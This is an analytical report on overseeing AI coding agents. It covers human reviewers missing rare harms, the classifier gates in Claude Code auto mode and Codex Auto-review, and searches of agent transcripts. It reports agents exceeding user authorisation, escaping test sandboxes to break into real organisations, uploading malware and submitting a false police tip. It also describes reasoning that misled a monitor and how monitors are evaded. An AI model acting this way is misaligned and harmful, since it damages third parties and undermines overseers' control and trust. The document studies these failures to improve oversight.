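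In the running example, 1.8% of flags are harmful, which is close to the harder of those two conditions. Without a monitor, only 0.01% of the actions reviewers read would be harmful, so flagging should help them by making harm less rare. Lowering the flag threshold to a 5% false-positive rate would give reviewers more to read, and because only 0.2% of flags would then be harmful, they might also be more likely to miss the harm they do read. The decision models kept *q* constant as the threshold moved. If *q* falls as harmful flags become rarer, the best threshold is higher than those models suggest.

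A reviewer who stops a bad deletion every day could still miss a much rarer kind of harm, such as a password leak that happens once a year. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

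People miss rare targets partly because they get used to finding none. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, which suggests that people want stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses came from answering too quickly, and that people caught them when they could correct their previous answer. An undo button on a review screen would be a simple way to allow such corrections, though Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct themselves.

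Hasty answers only partly explain why people miss rare targets. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) included experiments that showed items in rapid sequence, so viewers couldn't end the search early. They still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Making reviewers wait before they can approve a flag is therefore unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

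Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in 2007, and most failed. One that worked gave people short practice periods in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. The benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare. More recent experiments placed known targets among the ordinary images and told people whether they had found them. This also reduced misses, but mainly for the kinds of target the researchers had added. Seeded tests, which place known bad items in the review stream, could therefore improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it, provided someone has thought of the right kinds of harm to include.

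All of these experiments used images, which people search in seconds. Reading a command and working out what it will do is a different skill, so the direction of the effect probably applies to reviewing commands better than its size does.

### Separating the other causes

*Fatigue.* In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but so could learning, because each harmless prompt gives people more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so the testers who saw dangerous commands late may have been more careless to begin with, unless the position of those commands was randomized.

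A better design would give some people a rest halfway through. Tired reviewers should recover after the break, while those who have learned to expect safe prompts should keep approving prompts as before. Another design would keep the number of prompts constant and vary the share that are dangerous. Fatigue can't be the main problem in every setting, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study made only 12 decisions and still approved a quarter of the unsafe actions with the best display.

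The clearest evidence on time pressure comes from Olson and Sarter, who varied it directly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it took to fix the defect, so it doesn't by itself show that giving reviewers more time would help them find defects. An experiment that assigned different time limits to the same flags would settle this.

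*Lack of expertise.* The same study found that beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with professional technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants, 6.8% against 9.6% with the basic disclaimer. Li and colleagues think that the professionals concentrated on the quality of the agent's output and did not question how it worked. The difference is too small to show that expertise is harmful, but it suggests that expertise helps mainly with what an expert thinks to check.

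Researchers can't assign expertise at random, and experts may differ from beginners in other ways, such as patience. Researchers could control for these differences by giving the same reviewers flags from inside and outside their field.

*Over-trust.* In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect. Seeing the agent fail made them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result needs repeating with more participants. The design is still useful because it changes people's recent experience of the agent without changing their skill.

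To test whether prompting people to be suspicious helps, Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three warnings. With a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% reported noticing something wrong. The share was 20% with a reminder beside every response, and 25% among people who could receive an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output looked suspicious. That alert is the closest thing to a flag in any of these experiments. A reviewer whose job is to investigate alerts should do better than these participants, who were trying to finish a task.

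*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how people who hand their work to a machine get less practice at it, and so gradually become less able to notice when the machine goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Experiments that last an hour can't detect this decline. Researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and test them regularly.

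### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers a simple estimate of how many machines one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich called this number *fan-out*. If a machine can work unattended for a time *NT* (neglect time) and then needs attention for a time *IT* (interaction time),

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If a coding agent works for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one operator can handle 10 such agents, a fan-out of 10. The operator would be busy all the time and would have to reach each agent exactly when it needed attention.

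*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* adds the time machines spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, is working out what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In simulations, including these delays cut the predicted number of drones an operator could handle by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest source of delay. Capacity still fell by 36% under management by exception, which should shorten the queues. The same reductions would cut the ten coding agents to between three and six.

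The percentages come from drones and may not apply to software agents. Flags should reduce the delay caused by operators not noticing a problem, because they show where to look, but they don't help when the monitor misses a harmful action. The operator also still has to work out what the agent was doing, and this kind of information helped reviewers most in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

Developers who run several coding agents at once already face this problem. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface based on methods for managing human teams, such as agreeing on checkpoints and checking both a worker's approach to a task and their progress. Participants found that it helped them coordinate and monitor their agents. It is not yet known whether training in these methods makes people better supervisors.

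Fan-out also measures only whether the operator has time to respond. The testers in Anthropic's study had a chance to judge every dangerous command before it could run, but still approved 86% of them.

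## Records from coding agents whose actions are checked before they run

In Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model makes the decision those testers faced. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how often the model refuses an action, how often it misses a harmful one, and how often a person has to step in. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, though outside researchers have also tested auto mode.

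### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes a tool call, Claude Code runs it through a series of checks. Anthropic's original account and Anthropic's current documentation together give this sequence:

1. Rules written by the user or the company come first. A rule can forbid an action, require a person's approval, or allow a narrow command such as running a project's tests. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
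2. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because people can review them later through version control.
4. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. This covers shell commands, web requests, work handed to other agents, and changes to files outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
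5. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reads the same material, reasons about it, and makes the final decision.
6. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

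The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaves out the results because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some useful facts. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", for example, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

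A user's request can override many of the block rules, but only if it describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. By default, nothing the user says in auto mode can override the rule against sending private data outside. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code refuses the action, so a classifier failure delays work instead of letting actions run unchecked.

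### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026 Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it removes false alarms but inevitably also lets some harmful actions through.

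In the running example of 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, the first stage alone would raise about 8,500 flags and catch 9.3 harmful actions. Both stages together would raise about 408 flags and catch 8.3. The second stage therefore removes about 8,100 false alarms a day but lets one more harmful action through.

That drawback is small if people would otherwise have to read the flags. Two reviewers who can read 960 flags a day would reach 11% of the first stage's flags. If they chose flags at random and unread actions ran, they would stop about one harmful action a day, while the two stages would stop 8.3 without reviewers.

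The figures also imply that the second stage blocks about 89% of the harmful actions the first stage flags, which is *q*, the reviewer's catch rate, and 5% of the harmless ones. People using the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 76% of harmful actions and 14% of harmless ones. The actions they judged were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

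In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as agreement to a force-push. A hired reviewer might make the same mistake, but the user knows what they meant, so the remaining errors are the ones where asking the user would help most.

### Hardening and the change of default

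Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that Apollo shared its successful attacks, and that Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

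Because the attacks were unseen, the result is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had studied. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 real actions came from agents trying to help. The 7% therefore doesn't replace the 17%, and Anthropic cautions against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Enterprise accounts had to opt in for the time being. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. This moved many users from approve first to execute unless flagged without their choosing it, although anyone who had already set a different default kept it.

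### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies first on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the agent can normally edit files only in approved folders and can't use the network. Actions allowed inside the sandbox run without review. When an action would go beyond the sandbox, Codex ordinarily asks the user for approval, but with Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers the request instead.

This model reviewer receives more information than auto mode's classifier does. According to OpenAI's product documentation page *Auto-review*, it reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool results, and it can look at files before deciding. This lets it check facts that Anthropic's classifier can't, but it also reads text that an agent or an attacker might use to influence it.

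When Codex's model reviewer denies an action, it gives a reason, and the agent must find a safer route or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer checks that retry too, and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

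Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot from OpenAI's own use in April 2026:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the model reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. The researchers report that interruptions generally fall roughly 200-fold, and note that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

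To estimate recall, the researchers mostly used synthetic cases, because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. When hidden instructions prompted the agent to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data, it denied 99.3% of the actions. With deletions and data tampering included, the figure fell to 90.2%, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, which counts a success if the reviewer rejects any action in a run. That is easier than rejecting every harmful action.

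On real traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the out-of-sandbox actions that users had approved. The other 0.9% look like false positives, but users approve nearly everything, so some of those refusals may have been right.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review and that it doesn't guarantee security. It also isn't meant to stop a model that is hiding its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Ordinary mistakes inside the sandbox go unreviewed too. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within the permissions they were given.

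### How people use prompts and permissions

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account, and 97% according to its August one. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or its more cautious users may have changed how they work. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Plans get more attention than commands, although people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

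Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow certain shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. OpenAI found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of its own staff.

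These shortcuts can lead to lost files. In a statement republished by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in a handful of cases, mostly when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was running. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear.

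Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how these habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

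That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more harm. People most often interrupted to add missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers similarly said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky command. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more steering.

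The same survey found little evidence that people make up for giving agents more autonomy by checking more carefully elsewhere. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they used no more safeguards. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

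### The comparison of flagged sessions

Auto mode may still do better than the review people do in practice. In the tester experiment, it stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also compared the two in real use, taking sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

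A severity of 7 meant harm to a live production system, such as deleting rows from a company's database. Anthropic found harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how the flagging works. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions are longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the harmful share is 2.4%. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe, even though both modes had the same amount of harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number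 of sessions, flagged or unflagged, so readers can't rule this out.

Part of the gap could also reflect harm that auto mode prevented. If auto mode blocks a dangerous attempt, the safety systems might still flag the session for that attempt, and the grader would then find no harm, which would lower the percentage.

People probably also used the two modes for different tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. People who follow that advice put the sessions most capable of serious harm into the manual group.

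Task mix alone could account for the difference. Suppose that, in both modes, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that involve production and 1% of other flagged sessions. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto-mode sessions involve production, the overall rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%. These shares are invented, and a mix that uneven may be unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could explain part of the gap. Task mix is a weaker explanation at low severities, where access to production matters less.

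Differences between users could also matter, since people still had to choose auto mode. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code paired tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. It overstepped in none of the runs with that statement and in 17.1% of those without it. If people who chose auto mode wrote clearer instructions, their sessions would have been safer in either mode. But the choice of users could also make auto mode look less safe, because the developers who grant the most autonomy tend to approve actions less carefully. Longer sessions would also make it look less safe, since they give an agent more chances to do harm.

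The manual group may not have received much manual review either, because many users had written broad rules that could have let many commands run without anyone seeing them. The result may therefore compare auto mode with ordinary, loosely supervised use. That comparison is relevant to choosing a default, but it is weaker evidence about careful review.

Randomly assigning new users to auto mode or manual approval would resolve most of this uncertainty. Anthropic could then count serious harm per session and per completed task in a random sample that includes sessions its safety systems hadn't flagged. Without such a trial, the comparison is mainly evidence against the worry that auto mode makes ordinary use much more dangerous, and it doesn't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

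Companies' own records need similar care. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session of 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong denial, so the same figure could occur even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous.

### Tests by other groups

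In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's aim was clear, but the exact target or the acceptable level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

Part of the reason was that more than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which run without reaching the classifier. Among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

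These results are consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose cases where it is hard to tell whether the user consented, and Anthropic found most of its own misses in such cases. The real miss rate depends on how often dangerous actions follow from vague requests. If half of them did, and Ji and colleagues' rate applied to that half and Anthropic's to the other, auto mode would miss about 49%. The test came before the August hardening, which may have helped somewhat, although much of the context it added was about the state of the code, not what the user meant.

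*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode prevented only a modest share of the harm on two benchmarks. On SABER, a set of 682 realistic coding tasks with a hidden danger in each, harm occurred in 19.7% of runs with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode, but auto mode also reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 57.4% to 44.0%. On the other benchmark, where a tool with an innocent name does the damage, the harm rates were 71.6% with no approval step and 62.7% with auto mode.

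The comparison used an OpenAI model as the classifier, and the runs without approval used different agent software from the auto-mode runs, so it isn't a clean test of Anthropic's product. Wu and colleagues left out Codex because its default sandbox would keep most of the harmful actions in these benchmarks from reaching Auto-review.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell to 10.0% on the first benchmark and 6.9% on the second. The report also reduced false alarms: Caper's model blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to dangerous ones without the report, and 1.0% with it.

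Hossain and colleagues found something similar with people, who caught many more unsafe actions when the screen showed what had happened earlier. Even a better reviewer can do little to assess a command whose effects depend on files it hasn't read. Caper's method is also limited because it can't undo an email or a payment, and because a program may behave differently the second time it runs.

The only direct comparison of the two products is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions hidden in material the agent would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so their result reflects the underlying models far more than auto mode. Auto-review made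 a larger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the result.

This evidence does not justify approving every action automatically. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several coding agents with settings that skip confirmation turned on. The agents completed more tasks, but the success rate of attacks rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. Auto mode also skips routine prompts, but it replaces them with a classifier.

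### What reaches a person

At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, the running example's 100,000 daily actions would produce 7,200 requests to leave the sandbox. People reviewing them at three minutes each would need 360 hours a day, or 45 eight-hour shifts. If a model reviewed the requests first, about 30 a day would reach a person. Even at 20 minutes each, those would take ten hours.

The sandbox reduces requests by letting agents act freely where they can do limited damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing alone cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The rest of the reduction depends on the model being free to refuse actions without asking anyone. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built an earlier system in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive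 ones to a person. That design would have sent people about 72 of OpenAI's 720 requests instead of three.

The cases that still reach people are probably harder than average. If auto mode's false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. When three blocks in a row do occur, the agent usually either keeps attempting something it shouldn't or needs something the classifier wrongly treats as off limits, such as one of the company's own storage accounts. Telling these apart takes knowledge of the task and the organisation. Dangerous actions should also be much more common among these cases than among ordinary prompts, which should make people more alert to them. Neither company's figures cover what people decide in these cases or how often they are right.

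The decision also goes to the user who started the task rather than to a central team. This suits questions about what the user meant, and one person's backlog doesn't delay everyone else. But the user may be asleep, and then the work stops until morning or ends. The user may also want the task finished and approve the retry as quickly as any other prompt.

People do some of the review work in advance, when they configure the system. Auto mode initially treats a company's own servers and storage as external, so someone has to list the ones it can trust. OpenAI advises teams that get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox instead of setting the reviewer to approve more. An hour spent on such settings can prevent hundreds of false alarms, but a careless entry can let through just as many harmful actions.

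More human review capacity wouldn't help with the harmful actions these systems miss, because no one is asked about them. At Anthropic's 17% miss rate, 1.7 of the 10 harmful actions in the example would run each day. People would still let through far more if they approved every prompt as carelessly as the testers did.

People may also use the time they save to run more agents. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, and Nuro's engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once. If each agent used to work for three minutes between interruptions, and each interruption took three minutes to handle, a ninefold increase in working time would raise the number of agents one person can run from two to ten under the fan-out formula. Someone running ten agents would be as busy as before, but would spend the time on cases the model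 couldn't settle.

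## Searches and incident reports on harmful actions found after they ran

When a monitor misses a harmful action, people can find it only by searching the records. The software around an agent usually keeps a *transcript* of each session, containing the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. An organisation can search these transcripts in stages. A filter that uses little compute discards those with no sign of the problem, a language model scores the rest, and people read the highest-scoring ones.

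A search done after the actions have run has no veto window, so reviewers can take a week over a difficult case. It can cover a whole session at once, which helps when no single step looks harmful, and staff can repeat it when a better model is available. It can't prevent the action it finds, but it may still let someone stop the agent, warn the victims or fix the fault before it recurs.

Harmful sessions can slip through at every stage:

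share found = coverage × filter's recall × model's recall × reviewers' catch rate

Suppose the search covers 90% of transcripts and the filter keeps 95% of the harmful ones. The model then ranks 80% of those high enough for a person to read, and people recognise 90% of the harm they read. The search finds about 62% of harmful transcripts, even though every stage has a success rate of at least 80%. Review capacity affects the 80% figure for ranking, because a larger team can read further down the list.

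### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes the system OpenAI used to monitor its staff's coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

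OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) in five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour, such as an agent coherently scheming against its overseers.

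A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Even at an hour each, reviewing them would take little more than one full-time reviewer. If there were 30 million trajectories, only one in 30,000 produced such an alert, so the monitor did nearly all the sorting. If it rates a harmful session as trivial, no person may ever see that session.

The uncovered 0.1% of traffic would be 30,000 of 30 million trajectories. An agent in a custom set-up may have unusual permissions or lack the standard restrictions, so this traffic could carry more than 0.1% of the risk.

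OpenAI sends more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, but a decision takes longer because a reviewer still has to read the case. That is probably soon enough for a bad edit to version-controlled code, but it may be too late when agents try to upload files to the public internet, which OpenAI has also observed.

To show that the monitor works, OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is reassuring about visible misbehaviour, but employees report only what they notice, so a monitor could match all of their reports and still miss harm that neither people nor models easily recognise.

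The absence of top-severity alerts is also hard to interpret. If three conversations had warranted such an alert and the monitor had an even chance of detecting each one, there would be a one-in-eight chance that it missed all three. A scheming agent would try to make its work look ordinary, which could make the monitor's chances of detecting it much worse than even.

### Anthropic's widening search

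On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, staff identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

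The tests were hacking exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Staff found all three incidents within a day of starting to look.

That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. More careful reading of the original 141,006 transcripts wouldn't have found this incident, because they didn't include the missing set.

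Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training sessions and logs from subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those. The table shows how long people would have needed at three minutes a transcript:

| Transcripts | Number | Hours of human reading |
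|---|---|---|
| First search | 141,006 | 7,050 |
| Wider search, before filtering | 481 million | 24 million |
| Wider search, after filtering | 9.2 million | 460,000 |

The last figure is a year's work for about 230 people. Three minutes is also far too short to review the runs behind the four incidents, which each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and in some cases contained well over a thousand actions.

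Ten people have about 400 working hours in a week. At three minutes per transcript, they could read 8,000, fewer than one in a thousand of those that passed the filter. At an hour per transcript, they could read 400. In a search of this size, the model's judgement therefore almost entirely determines which transcripts people see.

Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding those four is some evidence that the search worked, but a search that found only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic designed the search after studying these incidents, so it may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones. The first scan also looked for internet access, so it could have discarded a session in which an agent did damage entirely inside a private network.

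The result also depended on how severe an incident had to be to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-browsing tool.

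Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of these cases came from the review that began in July. Reviewers looked first for incidents as severe as the earlier break-ins, then for less severe ones. Rijo also notes that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate an incident rate. In October the company was still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, along with its internal use of Claude and some of its training environments.

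### How long discovery took

Three cases have public dates that allow at least a rough calculation of the delay:

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | about 7 months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | Anthropic found it on 24 July | about 3 months |
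| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Police learned of it on 7 October | 81 days |

The last delay ends when the affected organisation heard about the action, so Anthropic discovered it sooner than the figure suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

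The spam marking limited the harm here, long before any reviewer at Anthropic could help. Similarly, in one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Claude had also used a security company's stolen credentials to reach more of that company's systems, and removing the package did not undo that access.

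Victims weren't a reliable source of reports either, so an organisation that waits for complaints could take a very long time to learn of a harmful action. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity.

These delays arose mainly because nobody had searched the relevant records earlier. Reading speed doesn't explain them, since the July search took only a day. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample, but a 10% sample would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs behind the four incidents.

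A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, on behalf of members of the US Congress, criticises the three-month delay and notes that Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The criticism of the timing is fair. How much earlier a routine search would have found the incidents is less clear, because a search can cover an incident without identifying it as one.

Faster review could have helped even after the first harmful action. A check every half hour, unlike one at the end of the session, could have interrupted a run lasting 10 hours or more. Four of the seven runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. If these happened one after another, a prompt review of the first could have prevented the other three.

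Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents and added live checks that block attempts to escape a test environment. In October it also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. This prevents many of the dangerous actions from happening at all, but it makes the tests less realistic.

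### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic ran part of its existing after-the-fact monitoring on the transcripts of the first three incidents to see whether it would have caught them. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 to read each session, then applied a second filter.

The monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor therefore treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

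This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, but the third incident is evidence against it. An internal research model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had attacked a real company. The monitor flagged that admission but nothing in the tool calls or results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning.

A search could run both versions and send human reviewers any session that either one flags. That would have caught all three incidents, but reviewers would also get the false alarms from both versions. Whether they have time for the extra reading depends on how often only one version flags a harmless session, which can't be estimated from three harmful transcripts.

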